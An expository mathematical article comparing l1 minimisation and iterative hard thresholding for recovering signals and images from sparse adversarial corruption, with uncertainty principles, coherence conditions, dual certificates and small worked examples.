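# Recovering signals from sparse adversarial corruption: l1 minimisation compared with iterative hard thresholding

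## What is sparse corruption, and how do the two methods try to undo it?

Sparse corruption is damage that touches only a few entries of a signal but may change each of them by any amount. A signal here is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, the samples of a sound recording or the readings of a set of meters. *Recovery of Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (Studer, Kuppinger and colleagues, 2011) gives the examples of clicks on an old phonograph record and errors in reading an unreliable memory. The corruption is adversarial when someone chooses the entries and their new values to do harm. *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues, 2025) mentions compromised routers that falsify traffic data and attacked power meters that inject false readings. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018)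 gives examples for images, including graffiti-like marks on road signs, eyeglasses that fool face recognition, and a patch that makes image classifiers label almost anything a toaster.

Undoing such damage requires redundancy. In a small example from Halder and colleagues, a device reads one unknown number three times and another twice, and an adversary may falsify one reading. A majority vote recovers the first number, but if the two readings of the second disagree, there is no way to tell which is correct. An ordinary image records each pixel only once, so the redundancy has to come from the image's structure. Both l1 minimisation and iterative hard thresholding (IHT) rely on natural images having few large coefficients in a suitable transform.

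### The model

A transform such as the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns, and the weights are called coefficients. For most natural images, a small share of the coefficients carries nearly all of the image's information. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, treats this as the observation that started the field. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, illustrate how rare such signals are. A 256 by 256 pixel image is a list of 65,536 numbers, and a person could draw such lists at random for a lifetime without getting one that resembles a picture.

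Real images are rarely sparse in the strict sense of having all but a few coefficients exactly zero. Blumensath and Davies therefore assume that the i-th largest coefficient has size at most R·i^(−1/p) for some constants R and p. With p = 1, the coefficients fall off at least as fast as 1/i, and the vector of coefficients outside the k largest has length at most a constant times R/√k. Keeping four times as many coefficients then halves this bound.

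Let n be the number of entries, x the list of coefficients, and F the n-by-n matrix whose columns are the wave patterns, so that F x is the clean image. F is orthonormal, meaning that its columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Its transpose Fᵀ (with complex conjugates, if F is complex) therefore turns an image back into coefficients. The adversary adds a vector e, and the defender sees

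y = F x + e.

Two whole numbers describe the problem. The sparsity level k is the number of large coefficients in x that count as the signal; the rest of x is the tail. The corruption budget t is the largest number of non-zero entries that e may have. (The letter F stands for the reverse map, from pixels to coefficients, in the paper by Bafna and colleagues, who accordingly write F⁻¹ where F stands here.)

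The non-zero entries of e can be arbitrarily large, and the defender does not know where they are. In inpainting, by contrast, the missing pixels of an image are in known places. Studer and colleagues allow data-dependent corruption, meaning that e can depend on both the signal and the transform, whereas an oblivious adversary has to choose e without seeing either. A worst-case guarantee is a theorem that holds for every signal and every corruption within the stated limits, so it covers both kinds of adversary.

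### Why keeping the largest coefficients fails

Since the image has few large coefficients, an obvious repair is to compress it: compute Fᵀy, keep the k largest entries and discard the others. This works well against small noise spread over the whole image, and badly here. The coefficients of the damaged image are

Fᵀy = x + Fᵀe,

and if e is a single entry of size E at pixel j, then Fᵀe is E times the j-th row of F (conjugated, if F is complex). In the discrete Fourier transform every entry of F has magnitude 1/√n. One pixel therefore moves every coefficient by E/√n. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784 and √n is 28, so an error of 2,800 in one pixel adds an error of magnitude 100 to all 784 coefficients. If the true coefficients are around 10, the list of the k largest now reflects the corruption and hardly anything else. Bafna and colleagues make the same point about a single pixel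 of extreme value, and conclude that the compressed image would be nowhere close to the original.

Pixels in an actual image file cannot take extreme values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves each Fourier coefficient by at most 1/28, and changing 30 pixels together can move one by slightly more than 1. The model is harsher than the application because it allows changes of any size. A defence that works against unlimited changes to t pixels also works against limited ones, but the converse is false.

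### Treating the corruption as part of the unknown

Both methods begin with the same rewriting. Let I be the n-by-n identity matrix, whose columns are spikes (vectors with a single entry equal to one). Then e = I e, and

y = F x + I e = [F I] (x, e),

where [F I] is the n-by-2n matrix made by setting F and I side by side, and (x, e) is the vector of length 2n made by stacking x on top of e. There are now n equations for 2n unknowns and infinitely many solutions. But the defender wants a particular one, with about k large entries in its upper half and at most t non-zero entries in its lower half. Finding a sparse solution to a system with too few equations is the central problem of compressed sensing, and its algorithms apply.

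The rewriting treats e as a second sparse signal to find rather than as noise to average away. Studer and colleagues stress that results based on the stacked form can guarantee perfect recovery however large the corruption is, provided it is sparse enough, whereas noise without structure generally makes perfect recovery impossible. If x is split into its k largest entries and its tail r, then y equals [F I] applied to the sparse part, plus F r. The remaining true noise is F r, which has the same length as r because F preserves lengths.

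### Norms, coherence, flatness and restricted isometry

Three norms measure the size of a vector. The l0 norm is the number of non-zero entries, the l1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length. (The l0 norm is not strictly a norm, despite its name.) For the vector (3, −4, 0, 0), they are 2, 7 and 5. The budget t limits the l0 norm of e, and the tail is measured by its l2 norm.

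The coherence μ of a matrix with unit-length columns is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. In [F I], the columns of F are perpendicular to each other, and so are the spikes, so only pairs of one wave pattern and one spike matter, and μ is the largest absolute entry of F. It lies between 1/√n and 1. If μ = 1, some wave pattern is itself a spike, and no method can determine whether such a spike belongs to the image or to the corruption. If μ is small enough relative to the number of non-zero entries, the sparsest explanation of the data is unique and l1 minimisation finds it. *Uncertainty Relations for Shift-Invariant Analog Signals* (2008) summarises this result for pairs of orthonormal bases.

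The flatness constant c is the smallest number for which every squared entry of F is at most c/n, so μ = √(c/n). Unlike μ, c does not shrink as n grows. The Fourier transform has c = 1, the best possible value. The cosine transform has c just under 2 for sound-like signals and just under 4 for images, where each pattern is a product of two waves. For 28-by-28 images, the cosine transform therefore has μ of about 2/28, or 0.07.

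A matrix M has the restricted isometry property if it nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. In the usual form, which Blumensath and Davies also state, the error constant δ is the smallest number with

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖M v‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for all vectors v with at most s non-zero entries, where ‖·‖ is the l2 norm. For the corruption problem the natural family is narrower: vectors with at most k non-zero entries in the upper half and at most t in the lower half. Suppose n = 4, every entry of F is +½ or −½, and k = t = 1. A coefficient a and a corruption b then give a squared length of a² + b² ± ab, which lies between ½ and 1½ times a² + b². So δ is ½.

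Bafna and colleagues define the restricted isometry property with plain lengths instead of squared ones, which gives the same matrix δ ≈ 0.29. Anyone comparing the constants of two theorems therefore has to check which definition each uses. Coherence is also more practical, because it can be calculated directly from the matrix, whereas Studer and colleagues note that the restricted isometry constant of a general matrix cannot be computed efficiently.

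### Basis pursuit

Searching directly for the stacked vector with the fewest non-zero entries that explains y is infeasible at realistic sizes. With 784 pixels and only three corrupted entries, there are about 80 million possible sets of positions for the corruption, not counting the possible positions of the large coefficients.

Basis pursuit replaces the count of non-zero entries by the l1 norm. The l1 norm still favours sparse vectors: (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) have the same length, but their l1 norms are 1 and 2. As a procedure:

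1. Choose a tolerance η at least as large as the l2 norm of the tail.
2. Among all pairs (x′, e′) for which y − F x′ − e′ has length at most η, find one that minimises ‖x′‖₁ + ‖e′‖₁.
3. Take x′ as the estimate of the coefficients and F x′ as the repaired image.

Step 2 is a convex problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. For real signals and η = 0, it is a linear program. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) had already used an l1 program to correct gross errors in a related setting, where there are more measurements than unknowns and the signal need not be sparse. In the paper's experiments, the program recovered the signal exactly even when a significant fraction of the measurements was wrong.

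### Iterative hard thresholding

IHT attacks the count of non-zero entries directly and gives up convexity. Blumensath and Davies start from v = 0 and repeat the update

v ← Hₛ(v + Mᵀ(y − M v)).

The bracketed term y − M v is the part of the data that the current estimate v does not explain. Adding Mᵀ times this remainder to v is a gradient step that reduces the squared error. The operator Hₛ then sets all but the s largest entries to zero. Ties for the last place are broken at random or by a fixed order.

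For the stacked problem it would be a mistake to keep the k + t largest entries of the whole vector, since a bright image could then fill every place and leave none for the corruption. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008) supplies the general remedy, which is to replace Hₛ by a projection onto whatever pattern of sparsity the problem has. *Approximation Algorithms for Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2014) cautions that this helps only if the projection is itself quick to compute. Here it is trivial: keep the k largest entries of the upper half and the t largest of the lower half. With M = [F I] and FᵀF = I the update simplifies to the form that Bafna and colleagues use:

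- new x = Hₖ(Fᵀ(y − old e))
- new e = Hₜ(y − F · old x)

Each round of iterative hard thresholding subtracts the current guess at the corruption from the observed data, transforms the result, and keeps the k largest coefficients. In the same round, it subtracts the current guess at the image from the data and keeps the t largest remaining entries. This requires one transform, one inverse transform, and some sorting, so a round takes very little computation when a fast Fourier or cosine routine is available.

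The original proof that the rounds converge, cited by Blumensath and Davies, requires a matrix that shrinks every vector. [F I] can stretch a vector by a factor of √2, so the proof does not apply. Convergence has to come from restricted isometry instead, and so depends on k and t being small.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) is another greedy method for the same problem. At each step, it adds the column of [F I] that correlates best with the unexplained remainder, then refits all the chosen columns by least squares.

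### A case small enough to do by hand

Take n = 4 and let F be ½ times the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). This F is its own inverse and has c = 1 and μ = ½. Let the true coefficients be x = (2, 0, 0, 0), so the clean signal is (1, 1, 1, 1). The adversary adds 10 to the first entry, so the defender receives y = (11, 1, 1, 1). The defender then runs IHT with k = t = 1.

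| Round | Fᵀ(y − old e) | Coefficient kept | y − F · old x | Corruption kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 5, 5, 5) | 7 | (11, 1, 1, 1) | 11 |
| 2 | (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | (7.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5) | 7.5 |
| 3 | (3.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25) | 3.25 | (10.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 10.25 |
| 4 | (1.875, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125) | 1.875 | (9.375, −0.625, −0.625, −0.625) | 9.375 |

Round 1 is plain compression, and its answer of 7 is far off. In each later round, the error in each half passes to the other half with the opposite sign and half the size, so it falls to a quarter of its size every two rounds. IHT succeeds, reaching a coefficient of 1.998 by round 10.

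Basis pursuit with η = 0 also succeeds. The true pair has a total l1 norm of 2 + 10 = 12, and the vector w = (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) can be used to show that this is the minimum. No entry of w or Fᵀw exceeds 1 in absolute value, so every pair consistent with y has a total l1 norm of at least w·y = 12. Only the first entries of w and Fᵀw reach 1, so no other pair attains this minimum. A vector like w is called a dual certificate, a short proof that a given sparse answer solves the l1 problem.

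If the adversary subtracts 10 from the first entry instead of adding it, y is (−9, 1, 1, 1). IHT keeps a wrong coefficient in rounds 1 and 3 but the right one in every other round, and still converges to the truth. Basis pursuit does not single out the truth, because two explanations tie. The true pair again has a total l1 norm of 12, and so does the explanation that the signal is zero and all four entries of y are corruption. A solver may return either one or a mixture of the two.

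Subtracting only 2 does more harm than the larger change. It gives y = (−1, 1, 1, 1), which four pairs explain exactly, each with one coefficient and one corrupted entry, so no algorithm can do better than guess among them. One is the true pair, and another is x = (0, 0, 0, −2) with e = (0, 0, 0, 2). IHT finds the true pair if it breaks ties in favour of the first position, but converges to the other pair given here if it favours the last.

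This four-entry example is weak evidence about which method is stronger. Studer and colleagues quote a standard sufficient condition that requires k + t to be below ½(1 + 1/μ). Here that bound is 1.5 and k + t is 2, so the condition did not guarantee the successes above, and the failures do not contradict it.

### What each method must be told

IHT needs both k and t as inputs. The defender can choose k in advance by looking at clean images; Bafna and colleagues used 40 coefficients for handwritten digits. The budget t is harder to choose because it describes the adversary, so they assume that the defender knows an upper bound on it. If t is set to 0, the corruption estimate stays at zero and IHT reduces to the plain compression that a single corrupted pixel can ruin.

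Basis pursuit needs η, a bound on the length of the tail, instead of k and t. This bound is a property of clean images, so the defender can estimate it without knowing anything about the attack. If η is too small, the constraint may exclude the true answer, and if η is as large as the length of y, the zero vector satisfies the constraint and the repaired image is blank. The theory still involves k and t, because any recovery theorem must specify how many large coefficients and how many corrupted entries it covers.

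Such theorems also let us compare the two methods. *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019) proves recovery guarantees for both against corruption with a bounded l0 norm, so we can check whether basis pursuit is ever guaranteed against a larger corruption budget than IHT. Each guarantee is a sufficient condition, a range of k and t within which the proof works, so a larger range could mean a stronger method or only a sharper proof.

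## How many corrupted entries can any method undo?

If two different pairs (x, e) within the allowed sizes produce the same data y, no algorithm can tell which is the true one. The sizes at which such pairs first exist set a limit against which we can compare both l1 minimisation and IHT. Donoho and Huo studied this question for spikes and sinusoids in *Uncertainty principles and ideal atomic decomposition* (2001). We first assume that the tail is zero, so x has at most k non-zero entries.

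### The uncertainty principle

Let p be a non-zero vector with a non-zero entries, and let its transform q = F p have b non-zero entries. The uncertainty principle is the inequality

ab ≥ n/c.

A vector therefore cannot be very sparse both before and after a flat transform. The single corrupted pixel that changes every Fourier coefficient is the extreme case. Riegler and Bölcskei (2018), in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery*, give a proof that needs only the l1 norm and the bound μ = √(c/n) on the entries of F:

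1. Each entry of q is a sum of entries of p, each multiplied by an entry of F. No entry of F exceeds μ in size, so no entry of q exceeds μ‖p‖₁.
2. Since q has b non-zero entries, ‖q‖₁ ≤ bμ‖p‖₁.
3. The inverse transform Fᵀ has entries of the same sizes, so the same argument in the other direction gives ‖p‖₁ ≤ aμ‖q‖₁.
4. Together these give ‖p‖₁ ≤ abμ²‖p‖₁. As p is not zero, abμ² ≥ 1, which is ab ≥ n/c.

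The Fourier case goes back to *Uncertainty Principles and Signal Recovery* (Donoho and Stark, 1989). Elad and Bruckstein proved the product form for any two orthonormal bases in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases* (2002). This form improved on Donoho and Huo's bound on a + b, which could be too weak by a factor of two.

### When the explanation is unique

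Suppose two different pairs explain the same data:

F x + e = F x′ + e′, so F(x − x′) = e′ − e.

The vector x − x′ is not zero, because otherwise e and e′ would be equal too. It has at most 2k non-zero entries, and its transform e′ − e has at most 2t. By the uncertainty principle 2k · 2t ≥ n/c. Two explanations therefore cannot coexist if

kt < n/(4c).

Studer and colleagues prove a version of this for general pairs of matrices and show how the condition relaxes when the defender knows where the non-zero entries are. If the defender knows the positions of the corrupted entries, e′ − e has at most t non-zero entries instead of 2t, and the condition becomes kt < n/(2c). If the defender also knows which coefficients are large, it becomes kt < n/c. For a Fourier transform with n = 64, kt must be below 16 if the defender knows neither, below 32 if the defender knows only the corrupted positions,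 and below 64 if the defender knows both.

The next table gives the largest budget t for which the condition guarantees a unique explanation in a 28-by-28 image (n = 784) when neither set of positions is known.

| Sparsity level k | Largest t, Fourier (c = 1) | Largest t, cosine (c just under 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | 9 |
| 10 | 19 | 4 |
| 20 | 9 | 2 |
| 40 | 4 | 1 |
| 80 | 2 | 0 |

Each doubling of k, the number of coefficients kept, roughly halves t, the number of corrupted entries. Bafna and colleagues kept 40 coefficients for handwritten digits, and at that k the guarantee for the cosine transform covers one corrupted pixel.

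Larger images do not raise the limit on t if k grows in proportion to n. If 5% of the coefficients are large, k is n/20 and the condition becomes t < 5/c, which allows four corrupted pixels with the Fourier transform and one with the cosine transform. If k and t are equal, both must stay below ½√(n/c). Studer and colleagues call this kind of limit the square-root bottleneck. Handling twice as many non-zero entries requires four times as many measurements.

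### Combs show that the limit is tight for the Fourier transform

Let √n be an even whole number, and let d be the comb with √n ones, at positions 0, √n, 2√n and so on, and zeros elsewhere. The discrete Fourier transform F leaves d unchanged (F d = d), because the √n sinusoids add up to 1 at multiples of √n and cancel everywhere else. So a sum of √n sinusoids equals a sum of √n spikes, and the uncertainty principle holds with equality.

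Now split the comb into halves, d = d₁ + d₂, with √n/2 teeth each. From F d₁ + F d₂ = d₁ + d₂ it follows that

F d₁ − d₁ = −F d₂ + d₂.

The left side is a signal with coefficients d₁ and corruption −d₁, and the right side is one with coefficients −d₂ and corruption d₂. Both produce the same data with k = t = √n/2. Since kt is then exactly n/4, the strict inequality in the uniqueness condition cannot be relaxed.

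With n = 64 the comb has teeth at 0, 8, 16, …, 56. Put the teeth at 0, 16, 32 and 48 into d₁ and the other four into d₂. The data y are then −½ at positions 0, 16, 32 and 48, +½ at the other twelve multiples of 4, and zero elsewhere. There are two ways to read them:

- The clean signal is +½ at all sixteen multiples of 4, and the adversary subtracted 1 at positions 0, 16, 32 and 48.
- The clean signal is −½ at multiples of 8 and +½ at the remaining multiples of 4, and the adversary added 1 at positions 8, 24, 40 and 56.

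Each clean signal has four non-zero Fourier coefficients and each attack changes four entries, so y gives no basis for choosing between the two explanations. If the attack budget falls to t = 3 while k stays at 4, then kt = 12 and no such pair exists. The four-entry example in the previous section is at the same boundary, since n/(4c) and kt were both 1, which is why some corruptions there had a unique explanation and one had four.

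Other combs show that the trade-off between k and t is not just a weakness of the proof. As Riegler and Bölcskei note, the Fourier transform turns a comb with spacing s into a multiple of a comb with spacing n/s. Splitting both combs in half gives ambiguous data for n = 64 at (k, t) = (1, 16), (2, 8), (4, 4), (8, 2) and (16, 1), all with kt = 16. In the last case, a single corrupted entry can make a signal with sixteen large coefficients unrecoverable.

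These worst cases require a particular clean signal and an adversary who chooses the corruption to match it. Ordinary images do not look like combs, and an oblivious adversary would choose the matching corruption only by luck.

### Other transforms and other lengths

For a general transform, kt < n/(4c) is sufficient for uniqueness. Recovery may still be possible when this condition fails, because the matching counterexample may not exist. The clearest example is the Fourier transform of prime length. *Discrete uncertainty principles and sparse signal processing* points out that a sum sometimes describes the trade-off better than a product, and Terence Tao proved such a bound for prime n, where a + b is at least n + 1. The explanation is then unique whenever k + t is at most (n − 1)/2. With n = 61, this allows k = t = 15, whereas the product condition guarantees uniqueness only up to k =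 t = 3. For the composite length n = 64, uniqueness does fail at k = t = 4.

That advantage of prime lengths is fragile because it depends on entries being exactly zero. A sum of sixteen neighbouring low frequencies of length 61 can have more than 99.9% of its energy in sixteen neighbouring entries. Splitting both sides in half gives two pairs with k = t = 8 that explain almost the same data, and a small tail would hide the difference. The product form is less sensitive to entries that are small but not zero. Riegler and Bölcskei show that if p has all but a fraction ε of its Euclidean norm on a entries, and q all but a fraction ε′ on b entries, then ab is still at least (1 − ε − ε′)² n/c, provided ε + ε′ < 1.

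They also prove that if F is replaced by a generic matrix (any matrix outside a set of volume zero), the explanation is unique whenever 2k + 2t < n. So the product limit does not hold for every matrix. But no choice of F allows k + t to exceed n/2. Any n + 1 columns of [F I] are linearly dependent, so if 2k + 2t is at least n + 1, some combination of at most 2k wave patterns and 2t spikes, with coefficients not all zero, adds up to zero. Moving half of the wave patterns and half of the spikes to the other side of the equation gives two explanations of the same data, as with the comb. For every transform, then, uniqueness is certain when kt < n/(4c) and impossible to guarantee when k + t > n/2, and between these limits it depends on the transform.

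A transform that is not flat can tolerate very few corrupted entries. Studer and colleagues give μ = ½ for the Haar wavelet transform of an image, whose finest patterns cover four pixels with values of ±½. If an adversary sets two of those four pixels to zero, no method can tell the damaged wavelet from a blank patch with two corrupted pixels. So t = 2 is enough to defeat every method at k = 1, however large the image is. The cosine transform of the 512-by-512 photograph in their experiments has μ of about 0.004. They kept the largest 15% of the photograph's coefficients and wrote text over 18.8% of its pixels. Given the positions of the text, basis pursuit restored the picture almost exactly with the cosine transform, but left a visible error with Haar wavelets.

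### Signals with a tail

We can't expect strict uniqueness once x has a tail, but the same limit still controls the error. Let η be a bound on the tail's length, and suppose a search returns a pair with at most k and t non-zero entries that fits y to within η. The true pair, with x cut to its k largest coefficients, also fits y to within η. The difference between the two pairs, a stacked vector v with at most 2k and 2t non-zero entries, therefore satisfies ‖[F I] v‖ ≤ 2η.

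*Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* shows that [F I] has restricted isometry constant √(ckt/n) for vectors whose two parts have k and t non-zero entries. For 2k and 2t non-zero entries, the constant is δ = 2√(ckt/n), which is below 1 exactly when kt < n/(4c). The error, which is the length of v, is then at most 2η/√(1 − δ). When kt is a quarter of its limit, δ is ½ and the error is at most 2.83η. As kt approaches the limit, the bound tends to infinity.

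### Why not simply search for the sparsest explanation?

Exhaustive search attains the limit. It solves a least-squares problem for each choice of k coefficients and t pixels and checks whether the result fits y exactly. When kt < n/(4c), the first exact fit is the true pair, because no other pair fits.

This l0 search needs t, or at least a bound on it, as an input. Minimising the total number of non-zero entries in x and e instead is safe only when k + t < √(n/c), the condition Elad and Bruckstein derive from their uncertainty principle. For n = 64 and the Fourier transform, that means k + t < 8. Suppose, for example, that the signal has one coefficient, at a single tooth of the eight-tooth comb, and the adversary subtracts the whole comb from it. Here kt = 8, well below 16, so a search with the budget t = 8 recovers the true signal. But the same data are also a sum of seven sinusoids with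 no corruption. That explanation has seven non-zero entries and the true one has nine, so a search for the smallest total returns the wrong signal. Their l1 norms are also 7 and 9, so basis pursuit, which has no separate limit on t, returns the wrong signal too.

The obstacle is again the number of combinations of positions, about 4 × 10⁷⁷ for a 28-by-28 image with k = 40 and t = 4. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note that the work grows exponentially and that finding the sparsest solution of a general linear system is NP-hard. This means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. The hardness result is about arbitrary matrices and leaves open whether the problem is easier for the matrix [F I].

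Checking an answer takes much less computation than finding it. Bruckstein and colleagues stress that one usually cannot verify that a proposed solution to a combinatorial problem is the best overall, but that here it is enough to count its non-zero entries. If kt < n/(4c), any pair with at most k non-zero coefficients and at most t corrupted entries that fits y exactly is correct, whatever method produced it. The defender only has to check the fit for IHT, because its output always stays within both limits, and only the counts for basis pursuit with η = 0, because its output always fits y exactly.

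## When does l1 minimisation recover the signal?

Basis pursuit avoids the search over positions, but it returns the true pair only if every other pair that fits the data has a larger l1 norm. This depends on the transform, on k and t, and on the weight given to a corrupted entry relative to a coefficient. Suppose first that the tail is zero and η = 0.

### Why a small l1 norm favours sparse vectors

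Among the solutions of a + 2b = 2, the one with the smallest Euclidean length is (0.4, 0.8), which has no zeros, and the one with the smallest l1 norm is (0, 1). Moving from (0, 1) along the line of solutions gives (2s, 1 − s) for a small positive s. This increases the l1 norm, because the first entry adds 2s and the second removes only s. It decreases the squared length, because the first entry adds only 4s² and the second removes about 2s. Squaring makes the contribution of a small entry much smaller, whereas the l1 norm counts its full size.

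The same argument applies to the corruption problem. Any other pair that explains y differs from the true pair by a non-zero null vector, which is a pair (p, −q) with q = F p that [F I] maps to zero. Adding this vector increases the l1 norm by the full size of each entry where the true pair is zero, and reduces it by at most the size of each entry where the true pair is non-zero. So l1 minimisation succeeds if every non-zero null vector has less than half of its l1 norm on the positions where the true pair is non-zero.

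Feuer and Nemirovski (2003), in *On Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, prove that this test is exact in the range where explanations are unique. If some null vector has half or more of its l1 norm on L entries, then some signal with L non-zero entries is not the unique solution to l1 minimisation.

### Dual certificates

Checking every null vector is impractical, so most proofs use a dual certificate instead, like the vector w in the four-entry example. Let K be the positions of the non-zero coefficients and T the positions of the corrupted entries. A dual certificate is a vector h of length n with two properties:

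- Fᵀh equals the sign of x on K, and h equals the sign of e on T.
- All other entries of Fᵀh and h are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

Let (x′, e′) be any pair that explains the data. No entry of Fᵀh or h exceeds 1, so

‖x′‖₁ + ‖e′‖₁ ≥ ⟨Fᵀh, x′⟩ + ⟨h, e′⟩ = ⟨h, F x′ + e′⟩ = ⟨h, y⟩.

The right-hand side is the same for every explanation. The inequality is an equality for the true pair because the signs match, so no explanation has a smaller l1 norm than the true pair. Another explanation can have the same norm only if it is zero outside K and T. If the columns of [F I] at those positions are linearly independent, the true pair is the only such explanation.

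The certificate depends on the positions and signs of the non-zero entries but not on their sizes, so once a certificate exists, an adversary gains nothing by making the corruption larger. The sign matters in that example, where w worked when the adversary added 10 but not when they subtracted it. The defender never has to compute h, because the argument only requires that h exists.

### The 2019 theorem for basis pursuit

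*Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* builds a certificate from the true positions and signs. Let S be the set of k + t columns of [F I] in use, A_S the matrix of those columns, and σ the list of the k + t signs. The proof has four steps.

1. By the restricted isometry bound, the eigenvalues of A_SᵀA_S lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, where δ = √(ckt/n). If δ < 1, this matrix has an inverse.
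2. Set h = A_S(A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹σ. This is the shortest vector that has the required inner product, +1 or −1, with every column in S. Its length is at most τ√(k + t), where τ = √(1 + δ)/(1 − δ).
3. Let a be a column outside S. The inner product of h with a equals ⟨(A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹σ, A_Sᵀa⟩. If a is a wave pattern, it is perpendicular to the other wave patterns and overlaps only with the t spikes in S. If a is a spike, it overlaps only with the k wave patterns in S. Each overlap is at most √(c/n), so the vector A_Sᵀa has length at most β = √(max(k, t)·c/n).
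4. The inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). So no entry of the certificate outside S exceeds θ = √(k + t)·β/(1 − δ).

The certificate is valid if θ < 1, and squaring gives the condition

(k + t)·max(k, t)·c/n < (1 − δ)².

For k = t, this becomes k < 0.414·√(n/c). With the Fourier transform and a 28-by-28 image, the theorem covers 11 coefficients and 11 corrupted pixels.

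The theorem also allows a tail. If η is the length of the tail, the error in the k large coefficients is at most

( 2τ√(k + t)/(1 − θ) · (1 + β/(1 − δ)) + 2τ ) · η.

The first term bounds what the estimate puts outside S. Let v be the difference between the estimated and the true stacked vector. As with exhaustive search, [F I]v has length at most 2η. Because the estimate has the smaller l1 norm, the part of v outside S has an l1 norm of at most 2η·‖h‖/(1 − θ). The factor √(k + t) comes from the length of the certificate, which has to match k + t signs. The factor 1/(1 − θ) measures how hard it is to distinguish an unused column from a used one. When θ is near 1, using a wrong column gives an l1 norm hardly larger than using the right ones, so a small tail can give the wrong column a large coefficient. The remaining factor and the final 2τ account for the resulting errors inside S.

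These constants are large. In the 28-by-28 Fourier case, the error bound is 16 times the tail when k = t = 5 (θ = 0.31) and about 260 times the tail when k = t = 11 (θ = 0.92). The corresponding bounds for exhaustive search are 2.5 and 4.3 times the tail.

### The exact recovery condition

For exactly sparse signals, *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) derives a condition that is sharper than this theorem's and predates it. Each column outside S is approximated by the linear combination of columns in S that is closest to it in Euclidean distance. If the absolute values of the combination's weights sum to less than 1 for every column outside S, then basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both recover every signal supported on S. Tropp calls this the exact recovery condition.

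The certificate in the 2019 proof uses the same weights as the exact recovery condition. Its entry at column a is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the sign of the corresponding true entry. For the worst pattern of signs, this equals the sum of the weights' absolute values. The exact recovery condition therefore holds if and only if the certificate is valid for every choice of signs.

The sum is easy to bound for a pair of orthonormal bases. Let a be an unused wave pattern, and let X be the t-by-k block of F with rows T and columns K.

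1. Write f for the t entries of a at the positions in T. None exceeds μ, so ‖f‖₁ ≤ μt.
2. Let u be the weights on the k wave patterns and w the weights on the t spikes in the best imitation of a. The least-squares equations are u + Xᵀw = 0 and Xu + w = f. The first has a zero on the right because a is perpendicular to the other wave patterns.
3. Substituting u = −Xᵀw gives w = f + XXᵀw. Multiplying by Xᵀ increases an l1 norm by a factor of at most μk, and multiplying by X by at most μt. Hence ‖w‖₁ ≤ μt + μ²kt‖w‖₁, so ‖w‖₁ ≤ μt/(1 − μ²kt) if μ²kt < 1.
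4. Since ‖u‖₁ ≤ μk‖w‖₁, the total is at most μt(1 + μk)/(1 − μ²kt). This is below 1 when 2μ²kt + μt < 1.

An unused spike gives the same result with k and t exchanged. Both hold when

2μ²kt + μ·max(k, t) < 1.

Elad and Bruckstein had found this condition two years earlier with a different proof. They relaxed the test on null vectors so that it depended on the two bases only through μ. This gave a linear program, and they bounded its minimum with a feasible point of the dual program. Donoho and Huo had already proved the standard condition k + t < ½(1 + 1/μ), but in Elad and Bruckstein's simulations l1 minimisation kept working beyond that limit, which led them to look for a better proof. In terms of k + t alone, their condition guarantees recovery when k + t < (√2 − ½)/μ, or about 0.91/μ. For the 28-by-28 Fourier case, the standard condition guarantees recovery for k + t up to 14, and theirs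 for k + t up to 25.

When the numbers of large coefficients and corrupted entries are equal (k = t), the condition becomes 2z² + z < 1, where z = μk. This factors as (2z − 1)(z + 1) < 0, so z < ½. Equivalently, k < ½√(n/c), which is also the limit below which the sparse explanation is unique. Unweighted l1 minimisation therefore recovers the signal for every k below that limit. For the Fourier transform with √n even, the split combs show that no method can guarantee recovery over a larger range of k.

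### Where the 2019 proof loses ground

At k = t the 2019 condition requires z < 0.414 instead of z < 0.5. The loss comes from step 4, which applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. That inequality is tight only when the two vectors point in the same direction, and here they cannot. The vector of overlaps A_Sᵀa is zero on one half, because an unused wave pattern overlaps only with spikes and an unused spike only with wave patterns. The sign vector σ has entries of size 1 in both halves, so its length √(k + t) includes both. At k = t, Tropp's calculation bounds the certificate by z/(1 − z), while Cauchy–Schwarz gives √2·z/(1 − z).

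The theorem can allow a tail without this loss. Its error bound comes from a textbook theorem by Foucart and Rauhut that works with any valid bound on the certificate outside S. Replacing θ with the sharper bound leaves the rest of the 2019 proof unchanged, so the theorem holds for compressible signals whenever 2μ²kt + μ·max(k, t) < 1. This also improves the error bound, which falls from about 260 to 66 times the tail for k = t = 11 in the example above.

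### Uneven splits

When k and t differ, even the sharper condition falls short of the uniqueness limit. Feuer and Nemirovski show that this gap is real by constructing counterexamples from Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same absolute value. For n = 128, the transform maps a vector p with sixteen ones to a vector q with eight entries of √2.

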